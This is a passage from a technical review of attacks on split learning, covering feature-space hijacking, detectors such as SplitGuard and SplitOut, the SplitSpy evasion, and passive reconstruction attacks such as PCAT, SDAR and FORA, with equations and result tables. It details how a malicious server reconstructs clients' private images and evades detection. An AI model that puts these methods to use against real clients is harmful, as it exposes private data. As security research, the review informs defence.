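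In the main experiments, the auxiliary images came from the same collection as the private ones, which favours the attacker, although Pasquini and colleagues also tested less suitable auxiliary data.

To infer one chosen attribute of each image instead of reconstructing it, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the decoder with a single-layer dense classifier and trained it with the encoder. The encoder learns to separate images with the attribute from images without it, and the client's network then learns to do the same. The attacker needs attribute labels for its auxiliary images. On CelebA and UTKFace, another face dataset, the server inferred whether the picture showed a man or a woman with over 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than full reconstruction took. In another test, on photographs of 40 people, it identified every person correctly.

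### Why checking the model's accuracy is not enough

Hijacking prevents the client from learning its own task, but Pasquini and colleagues argued that clients would struggle to detect the attack because they never have the whole model and cannot test it independently. In the vanilla form, the server can report a false accuracy. In the U-shaped form, the client computes the loss itself, but the server can train a second network on the client's activations and send that network's outputs to the client's final layers. The client then sees its loss fall as usual, while f receives gradients only from D.

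The client could instead train a small classifier on its own activations to check whether they are still useful for the task. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) tested this idea with a server that trained on random labels. On MNIST, the full model's accuracy fell to 8.6%, but a linear classifier attached to the client's layers still reached 91.5%, compared with 92.1% after honest training. The activations kept most of the information about the digit even though the training was worthless. A hijacking server also needs informative activations, so this test would probably miss it.

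The gradients are harder to disguise. The client receives them at every step, and an honest server's gradients depend on the labels.

### SplitGuard: sending some wrong labels

SplitGuard uses this dependence by having the client occasionally assign random labels to a batch. An honest server's gradients for that batch should be larger than usual and point in a different direction, because the random labels contradict what the model has learned. A hijacking server's gradients should look the same as before, since its loss does not use the labels.

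The client keeps the gradients from the randomly labelled batches in a set F and those from ordinary batches in a set R, which it divides at random into R₁ and R₂. Let θ be the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, and d the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = (θ(F,R) d(F,R) − θ(R₁,R₂) d(R₁,R₂)) / (d(F,R) + d(R₁,R₂) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then converts S to a score between 0 and 1. With the settings in the experiments, the score is σ(7S).

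If the server is honest, the angle between F and R might be 90 degrees (1.57 radians) and their difference in length 0.9, while R₁ and R₂ might be 30 degrees (0.52 radians) apart and differ in length by 0.1. Then S is about 1.36 and the score is above 0.999. If the server ignores the labels, F is just another random sample of gradients, so the two products are about equal, S is close to zero and the score is about 0.5.

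Erdoğan and colleagues tried four rules for raising an alarm, all with a threshold of 0.9. The "fast" rule uses the latest score once an initial period has passed. Another rule averages the last 10 scores, and a third averages the last 20. The "voting" rule divides all the scores so far into groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the group averages are below the threshold. They ran each rule 100 times against a hijacking server and 100 times against an honest one, using only the first pass over the data.

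Every rule caught every attack. For each rule, the table shows the percentage of honest runs that set off a false alarm, then the average fraction of the first pass completed when the rule caught an attack.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% / 0.016 | 9% / 0.016 | 20% / 0.11 | 90% / 0.12 |
| Average of 10 | 0% / 0.14 | 3% / 0.14 | 29% / 0.20 | 75% / 0.14 |
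| Average of 20 | 0% / 0.24 | 1% / 0.24 | 21% / 0.33 | 45% / 0.26 |
| Voting | 0% / 0.55 | 0% / 0.55 | 2% / 0.70 | 11% / 0.65 |

False alarms are a serious problem on harder tasks. A model that has barely learned to classify responds similarly to true and random labels, so an honest server looks like a hijacker. Even with the voting rule's 11% false-alarm rate, about eleven of every twelve alarms on CIFAR-100 would be false if one server in a hundred were hijacking its clients.

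Waiting reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. The server recovered little more than noise under the fast rule, and its CIFAR reconstructions under the voting rule still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals. Images of digits and clothes are easier to reconstruct, and the voting rule needs more than 500 batches to raise an alarm on those datasets, about half the number the attack needs.

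The random labels seem to do little harm to the model. The client discards its own updates from the batches with random labels, but an honest server cannot identify those batches and learns from them. With one batch in ten fully randomised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after three passes was 63.3%, compared with 64.2% without SplitGuard. On MNIST, accuracy was slightly higher with SplitGuard.

A server that sees the labels can evade SplitGuard. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced SplitSpy, an attack in which the server also trains an honest model alongside the attack. Images with random labels tend to produce large errors in that model. The server sends honest gradients for the images with the largest errors and hijacking gradients for the rest, so SplitGuard measures the difference that an honest server would produce. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, SplitSpy's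 scores were indistinguishable from those of honest training, even when the client randomised only 5% of the labels. Its reconstructions were about as good as those of the original attack.

Erdoğan and colleagues recommended the U-shaped form partly to prevent this kind of evasion, since it hides the labels from the server. Fu and colleagues reply that the server could first infer the labels from the gradients it receives, but they tested SplitSpy only with labels available.

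### The Gradients Scrutinizer: comparing images with the same label

Fu and colleagues' own detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, does not interfere with training, so the server has no interference to detect. The client compares the gradients of individual images within each batch. If the server is training honestly, two images with the same label should receive more similar gradients than two with different labels.

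The reason is easiest to see at the output of a classifier. An untrained model might give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for an image is then −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for the gradients of two images with the same label, which are identical, and about −0.11 for two images with different labels. The server's layers weaken this contrast on the way back to the cut, but did not remove it in the experiments.

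Fu and colleagues argue that under hijacking the expected difference between the two kinds of pairs is exactly zero. This is too strong. No label enters the discriminator's loss, but the gradient does depend on the activations, and pictures of ships and cats produce different activations. Some difference between the classes can therefore remain. It matters less in practice because the detector combines three measures:

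- the gap between the average similarity of same-label pairs and that of different-label pairs, which should be larger under honest training;
- the overlap between the two ranges of similarities, after removing outliers, which should be smaller under honest training;
- the error left after fitting a smooth curve to each average over time, which should be smaller under honest training because training against a discriminator is less stable.

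The client multiplies transformed versions of the three measures and converts the product to a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.49 indicates hijacking. Fu and colleagues chose this threshold and the seven other settings on Fashion-MNIST, then used them unchanged on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet.

The detector starts at the 50th step and bases each decision on a window of ten steps, so it can decide at step 59 at the earliest. It detected hijacking at that step on all four collections, when the server had recovered almost nothing. In the sample images, SSIM was then below 0.09 on every collection, compared with 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.66 to 0.75 on the others when the attack ran to the end. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* repeated the test on CIFAR-10, and the detector again detected the hijacking.

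Fu and colleagues show how the scores develop during training but give no true-positive or false-positive rates over repeated runs. This makes their results harder to judge than SplitGuard's, and it is unclear how often the detector would accuse an honest server. The detector is also less reliable with small batches. A batch of 64 images spread evenly over ten classes contains about 200 same-label pairs, while a batch of 16 contains about 12. With 16 images, the similarities fluctuated more and the scores were less distinct, though the detector still caught the attack. Uneven class sizes also made the scores less distinct on MNIST but had no obvious effect on CIFAR-10.

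Fu and colleagues then tried four ways to evade their own detector, and it caught all four. They mixed hijacking gradients with honest ones, made the discriminator depend on the labels, alternated between ten honest steps and ten hijacking steps, and gave the attacker's encoder the label as an extra input.

In the mixed attack, the server has difficulty hiding the hijacking gradients among honest ones. Even with a weight of 0.8 on the honest gradients, the reconstructions were reasonably good if the attack ran uninterrupted. On MNIST and CelebA, the mixed gradients also looked honest at first. But the classifier learned faster than the discriminator, so the classifier's gradients shrank and the hijacking gradients became dominant, which exposed the attack.

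### Detecting hijacking as an anomaly

Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues object that both detectors depend on many hand-chosen settings. In their alternative, SplitOut, the client first collects a sample of honest gradients by briefly training the whole model on 1% of its own data, which takes fewer than ten batches on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It then uses a standard outlier-detection method to check whether the server's gradients resemble that sample.

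In 100 runs on each dataset, SplitOut detected the original attack every time, within about the first 1.3% of the first pass through the training data. It raised no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. SplitOut requires the client to run the full model, or a reasonable substitute, for a short time, which may be practical for a hospital but not on a phone.

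Researchers have since disputed how far clients can rely on detection. Khan and Michalas consider the original attack detectable but list several stealthier variants. None of the three detectors has been tested against a server that trains honestly at first and begins hijacking later. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues warn that SplitOut may struggle in this case, because honest gradients from late in training could look like outliers compared with a sample collected at the start.

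## Training a shadow client through the server's own layers

The hijacking detectors all examine the gradients that the server returns, so they cannot detect an attack that leaves those gradients correct. Gao and Zhang (2023) proposed such an attack, PCAT ("pseudo-client attack"). A passive server attaches a shadow model f̃ to its own layers g, trains f̃ until the two together classify images correctly, and then trains a decoder on the output of f̃. The server does not need to know the client's architecture, but it needs some labelled images for the same task, about 0.1% to 5% as many as the client has.

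Gao and Zhang aimed to imitate the client's layers as well as reconstruct its images. A server that can imitate those layers can run the finished model alone, without sharing the revenue with the client whose data trained it. Gao and Zhang therefore measured both how accurately g(f̃(x)) classifies new images and how closely the attack reconstructs private ones.

### What the server's layers reveal

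The server trains the shadow model as in He and colleagues' query-free attack, holding g fixed and minimising

ℓ(g(f̃(x′)), y′),

where y′ is the label of the auxiliary image x′.

The loss carries information about the client because g has adapted to f. If the client's fifth output map responds to vertical edges, for example, the filters in g that process that map are tuned to vertical edges. If f̃ put those edges in the ninth map instead, g would classify the images badly. A network trained from scratch could arrange its maps in any order, but the gradients passed back through a fixed g steer f̃ towards an order that suits g.

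Zhu and colleagues argue that g also memorises some information about the private images. *LightSplit* (2026), a proposed defence, describes this as information about the distribution of the private data.

Gao and Zhang tested how much g contributes by giving the server just ten MNIST images, one for each digit. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional classifier, with two layers on the client's side.

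| What the server trains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A whole model on its ten images, without g | 51.33% |
| A shadow model on the same images, after split learning has finished | 83.05% |
| A shadow model on the same images, alongside the client | 90.7% |
| For comparison: the real split model, trained on 60,000 images | 99.18% |

The first two rows use the same images, so the rise from 51% to 83% comes from g. The rise doesn't show that f̃ resembles f. When the later layers already work well, the earlier ones have less to learn, which would help a shadow model even if it represented images differently from the client.

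### Training alongside the client

The third row comes from starting the attack while the client is still training. Gao and Zhang first saw the benefit of this when they copied a complete digit classifier using 100 images. The copy reached 73.5% accuracy when it learned from the images alone, 82.1% when it learned from the finished classifier's outputs, and 88.4% when it learned from the classifier's outputs during training.

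In split learning, each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. The server receives z = f(x) and the labels y, as usual.
2. It picks auxiliary images x′ that have the same labels.
3. It passes z and f̃(x′) through g separately and computes a loss for each.
4. From the client's loss, it calculates the gradient it returns to the client and the update for g.
5. From the shadow model's loss, it calculates an update for f̃ alone.

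The shadow model's loss never changes g, so the client trains exactly as it would without an attack. The server has to run an extra pass through f̃ and g at every step.

Gao and Zhang attribute the benefit of starting early to the guidance the attacker gets from intermediate versions of g. An attacker who waits until training ends has to fit f̃ to the finished g from a handful of images, while one who starts early can fit it to a series of versions, each only slightly different from the last. Starting early makes the shadow model learn more slowly but end up more accurate.

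The same pattern held on larger tasks. The table gives each approach's accuracy with two layers on the client. Tiny ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Server's images | Without g | After training | Alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 63.4% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 74.2% | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,000 | 13.6% | 69.8% | 73.5% |

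Most of the improvement comes from having g, and training alongside the client adds another four to five points. The server's images in these tests came from the client's own training set, which favours the attacker.

Step 2, which Gao and Zhang call label alignment, makes the attack somewhat stronger. The gradients depend on the labels, so f and f̃ receive more similar updates if both process, say, the same mixture of threes and sevens. Alignment reduced the shadow model's shortfall in accuracy from 1.95 to 1.09 percentage points with 25 images per class on MNIST, and from 9.06 to 6.01 points with 100 per class on CIFAR-10.

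The server can also do better by delaying the shadow client's training. In the first few batches, g is close to random, and its gradients may push f̃ in the wrong direction. With one image per digit, waiting until the 100th batch raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%, although a difference that small might depend on which ten images the server holds. If the server waits too long, it misses the intermediate versions of g. Gao and Zhang recommend starting when the real model's loss begins to fall, which the server can observe in vanilla split learning.

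### From the shadow model to the images

Once f̃ is ready, the server reconstructs images in three stages:

1. It trains a decoder for f̃ on its auxiliary images.
2. It applies the decoder to the client's activations z, which it has stored, and obtains a rough image x̂.
3. It holds f̃ fixed and adjusts x̂ until f̃(x̂) is close to z.

The third stage is the white-box search of He and colleagues with f̃ in place of f, but it starts from a rough picture instead of a grey square. Gao and Zhang added this stage because a decoder trained on so few images produces coarse results. Unlike UnSplit, the search does not have to find the client's weights at the same time.

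Gao and Zhang compared the function their attack stole with the one UnSplit stole. Their server had 5 private images per class on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, while UnSplit uses none. The two attacks also targeted different models, so the table gives each copy's accuracy beside its original's.

| Dataset and cut | UnSplit's copy / original | PCAT's shadow / original |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 93.8% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 99.0% |
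| MNIST, 2 layers | 63.3% / 98.0% | 96.8% / 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 layer | 43.7% / 71.0% | 91.1% / 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers | 22.1% / 71.0% | 78.6% / 93.2% |

Erdoğan and colleagues reported the 63.3% figure for six layers. Gao and Zhang count a convolution, its activation function and the pooling after it as one layer, which probably explains the difference.

PCAT's large advantage here is in classification. For the images, Gao and Zhang show sample pictures and the distribution of SSIM scores, and both favour PCAT. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, which proposes a rival attack, gives averages for both methods. Its CIFAR-10 tests targeted MobileNet, a compact classifier, and gave PCAT 5% of the private images. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM.

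| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 11.0 / 0.17 | 10.5 / 0.10 | 11.1 / 0.10 | 8.6 / 0.11 |
| PCAT | 22.1 / 0.85 | 17.3 / 0.64 | 13.2 / 0.29 | 11.1 / 0.12 |

UnSplit scored below 12 dB at every cut, which is worse than a flat-colour image, and PCAT recovered very little from the third layer onwards. On the CelebA faces, even with 10% of the private images, PCAT reached an SSIM of only 0.33 at the shallowest cut.

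The stolen function degrades much less than the reconstructed images as the cut moves deeper. When Gao and Zhang moved the cut in a MobileNet from the first layer to the fourth, the shadow model's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell only from 79.0% to 68.6%. The image results come from a different dataset, so the two are not strictly comparable, but an attacker who judged the fourth cut by its accuracy would expect far better images than ones with an SSIM of 0.12.

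In another of their experiments, the client added random noise to its activations on Tiny ImageNet, and the shadow model became more accurate while the reconstructed images got worse. As the noise increased, the shadow model's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.5%, which Gao and Zhang attribute to the real model learning more slowly and being easier to keep up with. The mean squared error of the reconstructed images rose about tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.369, though much of this error may come directly from the noise, since the decoder receives corrupted activations.

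### Why serving g equally well is not enough

The loss ℓ(g(f̃(x′)), y′) depends on the shadow model's activations only through g's output. If g maps two sets of activations to the same output, the loss is the same for both.

Suppose the client sends two numbers, (a, b), where a depends on the shape of a digit and b on the brightness of the background. Brightness doesn't help identify the digit, so g uses only a. A shadow model that sends (a, −b) therefore gets exactly the same predictions as the client. Its decoder learns to map a low second number to a bright background. When the server applies this decoder to the client's activations, the reconstructed images have inverted background brightness.

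The refinement stage cannot correct the mistake because it searches for the image whose shadow activations equal z, and that image has the background reversed.

A real network leaves far more room for such differences. With ResNet-20 cut at level 7, g reduces 4,096 activations to ten class scores, and the loss only rewards a high score for the correct class. A decoder needs the details that distinguish one photograph of a ship from another, but those details hardly affect this loss.

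Research on model stitching points to the same problem. Stitching joins the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another, usually through one small trainable layer, to test whether the second network can use the first one's activations. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reported that CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different random weights could be joined at any layer with little loss of accuracy. This helps explain why a shadow client can work with g. But in *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when joined at layers of very different depths. They suspected that the joining layer was producing different activations that happened to give similar results.

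Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this suspicion on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. They trained the joining layer to produce correct classifications while both halves stayed fixed, then trained a detector network to tell the resulting activations from those the later layers normally receive. Accuracy was mostly excellent, but in most cases the detector separated the two kinds of activation completely. When they instead fitted the joining layer to reproduce the normal activations directly, it reached high accuracy only where its activations also looked normal.

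PCAT trains f̃ with the first kind of loss, and f̃ is an entire network, with much more freedom than a single joining layer. An attacker cannot use the second kind, because it requires the activations of f and f̃ for the same image. Balogh and Jelasity found exceptions in early layers, which still produced normal activations when joined to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. They did not study attacks, but these exceptions are consistent with PCAT's better reconstructions at shallow cuts.

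A further problem arises for a decoder because it has to work backwards from activations to inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that checking whether later layers can use a set of activations may miss differences in which inputs produce them.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* measured the mismatch in PCAT. With the cut after the second layer, the cosine similarity between the shadow model's activations and the client's was 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CelebA. UnSplit's copies scored lower, at 0.20 and 0.33. Gao and Zhang had concluded that the PCAT shadow model's activations were very close to the client's, citing mean squared differences as low as 0.013 on CIFAR-10. A mean squared difference is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are, whereas cosine similarity does not depend on their scale.

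### A stripped-down version that fails

To isolate the problem, Zhu and colleagues used a simpler attack they call naïve SDA ("simulator decoding attack"). The shadow model f̃ has the client's architecture but its own random starting weights. After each ordinary training step, the server trains f̃ on a batch of auxiliary images with g fixed, and trains the decoder on the output of f̃. The attack has no label alignment, late start or refinement.

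The experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20 at split level 7, with half of the dataset for the client and half for the server. The classification loss of g(f̃(x′)) on the auxiliary images settled at about the same level as the loss of g(f(x)) on the private images, so the shadow client f̃ worked with g about as well as the real client f did. The decoder also reconstructed the auxiliary images with very little error, but its error on the client's activations never settled, and the reconstructed images were unclear.

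An attacker would have trouble noticing this failure. It can measure the first two quantities, which both look excellent, but not the third.

Zhu and colleagues consider PCAT to be the same attack with minor improvements, and found a similar gap between its errors on auxiliary and private images. Their results at four split levels, as mean squared errors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, were:

| Attack | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
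|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAT | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| UnSplit | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.066 |

At level 4, PCAT's error was less than half the flat-colour error of 0.063, but at level 7 it was only about a tenth lower. On STL-10, a collection of 13,000 larger photographs, PCAT's error was higher than UnSplit's at three of the four levels.

These figures may understate how well the attack works. Gao and Zhang's code was not available, so Zhu and colleagues rebuilt PCAT from the published description. They mention label alignment and a delay of 100 batches in their version, but not the refinement of each image. They were also comparing PCAT with their own method. Their network was narrower than Gao and Zhang's, and their cuts were deeper. But they gave the server far more auxiliary images than Gao and Zhang had, and the attack still failed at the deepest cut.

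Zhu and colleagues blame overfitting, arguing that f̃ trains only on the auxiliary images and so learns patterns that do not carry over to the private ones. This may well contribute, especially on a small collection such as STL-10, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation when the server holds half of CIFAR-10, drawn from the same source as the client's half. The shadow model in the two-number example would fail however many images it trained on. Running the decoder on f̃(x) for images that neither f̃ nor the decoder was trained on could separate the causes. A low error would mean that the decoder generalises well and that the fault lies in the difference between f̃ and f.

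The U-shaped form constrains f̃ even less, because PCAT must also train a second shadow model h̃ in place of the client's final layers h, and the two shadow models on either side of g can adjust to each other. Gao and Zhang still inferred 98.2% of the private labels on MNIST with 25 images per class, and 93.2% on CIFAR-10 with 250. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, label accuracy averaged 88.7% at level 4, with large differences between runs, and 15.5% at level 7, where guessing would give 10%. The image error at level 7 was 0.095, well above the error of a flat-colour image. Zhu and colleagues point out that a deeper cut leaves g with fewer weights and therefore less information about the private data.

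In both forms, the activations z influence f̃ only indirectly, through their effect on g. Gao and Zhang count this as a strength, because disguising the activations does little to stop the server from stealing the client's function. For reconstruction, however, it leaves evidence unused, since the server receives a new batch of z at every step and could compare it with the output of f̃, as later attacks do with discriminators.

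## Matching the shadow model's activations to the client's

Zhu and colleagues improved on their naïve attack by having the server compare the shadow model's activations with the ones the client sends. The improved attack, SDAR ("simulator decoding with adversarial regularization"), keeps the shadow model and decoder and adds two discriminators, one for activations and one for reconstructed images. The server remains passive.

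### The four losses in SDAR

In the table, x is a private image with activations z = f(x), and x′ is an auxiliary image with label y′. D₁ gives the probability that a set of activations came from the client, and D₂ gives the probability that an image is a real photograph.

| Network | Loss it minimises |
|---|---|
| D₁ | −log D₁(z) − log(1 − D₁(f̃(x′))) |
| Shadow model f̃ | ℓ(g(f̃(x′)), y′) − λ₁ log D₁(f̃(x′)) |
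| D₂ | −log D₂(x′) − log(1 − D₂(decoder(z))) |
| Decoder | ‖decoder(f̃(x′)) − x′‖² − λ₂ log D₂(decoder(z)) |

The first term of the shadow model's loss is the one PCAT uses, which is lower when the server's layers g classify f̃'s output correctly. The second term penalises activations that D₁ identifies as the shadow model's. Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02 so that the penalty would not outweigh the classification loss. If D₁ gives the shadow model's activations a probability of 0.01 of being the client's, the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6, or 0.092. If D₁ can only guess, giving a probability of 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.014.

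The decoder's first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds auxiliary images from the output of f̃. The second term uses the client's real activations. The server has no original to compare decoder(z) with, but D₂ has learned from the auxiliary images what photographs look like, so it can still score whether the result looks like one. The weight λ₂ is only 0.00001 because squared pixel errors are much smaller than classification losses.

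One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. The server receives z and the labels, updates g and returns the gradient to the client, as in ordinary split learning.
2. It draws a batch of auxiliary images and computes f̃(x′), then passes the result through g without changing g.
3. It applies the decoder to both f̃(x′) and z.
4. It updates f̃, the decoder and the two discriminators, each with its own loss.
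5. It keeps decoder(z) as its reconstruction of the current private batch.

The client's layers keep changing during training, but D₁ receives fresh activations at every step, so f̃ can follow the changes. In PCAT, a change in f affects the shadow model only after g has adapted to it.

### What the first discriminator adds

D₁ helps in the two-number example where PCAT fails. The client sends (a, b), where b records the brightness of the background, and the shadow model sends (a, −b), which g classifies equally well. If most of the photographs have dark backgrounds, the client's second number is usually negative and the shadow model's is usually positive. D₁ can learn this difference, and the penalty pushes f̃ to reverse the sign of its second number.

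D₁ would not detect the mistake if bright and dark backgrounds were equally common for every shape. The two collections of activations would then look alike, even though each picture's background was reversed. The server never has the outputs of f and f̃ for the same private image, so D₁ can only compare the two collections as a whole. D₂ might still help if pictures with reversed backgrounds look unnatural.

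In vanilla split learning, the server also gives the labels to the decoder and both discriminators. A small network turns each label into a list of 50 numbers and then into an extra map, which is stacked on the activation maps. At split level 7, the decoder receives 64 activation maps and a 65th map that encodes the class. D₁ can then compare the client's activations for ships with the shadow model's activations for ships, which is a finer test than comparing activations for all the images at once. The improvement may be small when the activations already reveal the class, as they often do near the end of a classifier.

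### How well SDAR reconstructs images

Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on four image datasets, giving half of each to the client and half to the server. CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 are harder than CIFAR-10 because they have more classes or larger images. Each run lasted 20,000 batches, and the table gives mean squared errors averaged over five runs with ResNet-20.

| Collection | SDAR, level 4 | PCAT, level 4 | SDAR, level 7 | PCAT, level 7 | UnSplit, level 7 |
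|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0096 | 0.0185 | 0.0220 | 0.0430 | 0.0720 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0174 | 0.0390 | 0.0300 | 0.0484 | 0.0786 |
| STL-10 | 0.0234 | 0.0692 | 0.0340 | 0.0747 | 0.0698 |

On CIFAR-10, an image filled with the average colour has an error of about 0.063. SDAR's error is about 87% lower than this at level 4 and 66% lower at level 7, while PCAT's is 62% and 10% lower. SDAR therefore does slightly better at level 7, the deepest cut, than PCAT does at level 4, the shallowest. In decibels, SDAR's errors correspond to about 20.8 and 16.7, and PCAT's to 16.3 and 12.5.

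Zhu and colleagues give no flat-colour baseline, but UnSplit can serve as a rough substitute because it starts from a uniform grey image and its final error on CIFAR-10 is close to that of a flat colour. Compared with UnSplit, SDAR removes about half the error on STL-10 at level 7, while PCAT recovers nothing.

An independent test supports the CIFAR-10 figures. As a baseline for its proposed defence, *LightSplit* ran the published SDAR code without any protection and measured errors of 0.0090 at level 4 and 0.0219 at level 7. The SSIM scores were 0.79 and 0.57, both well above 0.3, the level below which He and colleagues considered an image unrecognisable. The LPIPS scores were 0.28 and 0.44, but they were measured on only 20 images.

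The sample pictures in Zhu and colleagues' paper show the best of five runs, so they look better than a typical result. The averages are a more reliable guide to what an attacker can expect.

Researchers have not agreed on an error above which an image counts as safe. *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a defence as successful against one active attack when the mean squared error exceeds 0.025. By that standard, SDAR succeeds at all four levels on CIFAR-10 but fails at level 7 on Tiny ImageNet and STL-10. But for UnSplit, the same paper sets the threshold at 0.1, which is higher than the error of a flat-colour image on CIFAR-10.

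SDAR beat the final results of the earlier passive attacks within the first few passes over the data. Its error kept falling until the end of training, with no sign of overfitting. A client that trains for longer therefore gives the server more activations to learn from and a better decoder to apply to them.

The attack is somewhat harder when several clients hold different data. Zhu and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet among clients that took turns training, so that no two clients shared a class. At level 7, the error rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten. The researchers suggest the error rose because the clients' conflicting updates make it harder for the networks to converge. The server knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect suitable auxiliary images for each client.

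### Which part of SDAR matters

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of SDAR one at a time to see how much each contributed. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at level 7 and the share of the flat-colour error that each version removes.

| Version | Mean squared error | Flat-colour error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full SDAR | 0.0212 | 66% |
| No labels for the decoder and discriminators | 0.0229 | 64% |
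| No D₂ (images) | 0.0234 | 63% |
| No D₁ (activations) | 0.0579 | 8% |
| No discriminators | 0.0607 | 4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from D₁. Without it, SDAR is no better than PCAT, even though D₂ still trains the decoder to produce realistic images. D₂ has no influence on the shadow model f̃, so it cannot correct a decoder trained on the wrong activations.

The small benefit of D₂ may be partly due to chance. Removing D₂ raised the error by 0.0022, while the standard deviations across the five runs were 0.0019 and 0.0015. The settings also leave D₂ with little influence. When D₂ can only guess, its penalty adds about 0.000007 to the decoder's loss, compared with reconstruction errors in the hundredths or thousandths. Zhu and colleagues also scaled its learning rate by λ₂ to 0.00000001, so its weights may have barely changed from their random starting values by the end of training.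 A stronger image discriminator might contribute more, but this experiment did not include one. The effect of the labels is about as small and just as uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the benefit of D₁ to reduced overfitting. The experiment is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that D₁ gives the server direct evidence about f that g does not provide.

None of the versions in the table drops the classification loss, so the experiment does not reveal whether D₁ would work without g.

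### SDAR against U-shaped split learning

In the U-shaped form, the server needs a second shadow model h̃ for the client's final layers, as it does in PCAT. It trains f̃ and h̃ together, with g fixed between them, until h̃(g(f̃(x′))) predicts the labels of the auxiliary images. It still uses both discriminators but cannot give them the private labels. Once h̃ works, the server can infer those labels by computing h̃(g(z)) from the client's activations z.

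The two shadow models can still adjust to each other instead of coming to resemble f and h. Zhu and colleagues found that adding errors to the auxiliary labels reduced this problem. For each image in a batch, the server uses a random label with probability p, which they set to 0.2 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Since one random label in ten is correct, about 18% of the labels are wrong.

The server draws new random labels for every batch, so an image with a wrong label on one pass usually has the right one on the next. This makes it harder for h̃ to memorise a label for each image and favours features that the whole class shares.

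Without the random labels, label inference accuracy at level 7 fell sharply, almost to zero in the worst run. Random guessing would give 10%, so the shadow models in that run had probably learned to confuse the classes systematically. The image reconstructions also worsened.

With the random labels, SDAR reconstructed images about as well as in the vanilla form. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

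| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image error, vanilla | 0.0084 | 0.0118 | 0.0140 | 0.0212 |
| Image error, U-shaped | 0.0085 | 0.0120 | 0.0138 | 0.0247 |
| Private labels inferred, U-shaped | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

The label accuracy is higher than the 91% or so that a ResNet-20 usually achieves on new CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that g retains information about the private images it trained on. Although the server never trains f̃ or h̃ on those images, h̃(g(z)) classifies them almost as accurately as if it had.

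Labels are harder to infer when there are more classes. With ResNet-20, accuracy was about 74% to 75% on CIFAR-100 and 37% to 42% on Tiny ImageNet. Reconstruction quality fell much less. At level 7, the image error was 0.0227 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.0220 in the vanilla form, and 0.0348 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.0300. The Tiny ImageNet images were still reasonably good when h̃ got most of the labels wrong, although Zhu and colleagues attribute the good reconstructions in the U-shaped form to an accurate h̃. This fits the finding that D₁ accounts for most of the attack's success.

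The U-shaped results somewhat favour the attacker because Zhu and colleagues tried several values of λ₁ and p for each collection and network and reported the best results. They also restarted a few runs that failed to converge. They argue that a real server could do the same, since it can store the activations, run the attack several times and keep all the sets of images. The server would still have to choose among them without seeing the originals.

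### FORA: matching activations without labels or g

SDAR needs labelled auxiliary images, and their classes must be among those the client uses. Zhu and colleagues left open whether a passive attack could work with unlabelled images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* presents a passive attack, FORA ("feature-oriented reconstruction attack"), that seems to do so, at least when the cut is not too deep.

The idea behind FORA comes from a comparison of three face classifiers, all trained to recognise smiles with the same settings but different random starting weights. Heat maps of which parts of a photograph influenced their intermediate activations looked clearly different. An attacker who trains a separate model for the same task will therefore probably end up with different activations, even if the attacker knows how the client trains. The paper calls a model's tendency to respond to particular parts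 of an image its "representation preference", and FORA tries to copy the client's preference directly from the client's activations.

FORA trains its shadow model to minimise

log(1 − D(f̃(x′))) + MK-MMD(f̃(x′), f(x)).

The first term falls as the discriminator D misclassifies more of the shadow model's activations as the client's. Feature-space hijacking uses the same kind of discriminator, but trains the client's model to match the attacker's. The second term is a distance between the two collections of activations. Neither term uses labels or the server's layers g, so the attack works the same way in vanilla and U-shaped split learning.

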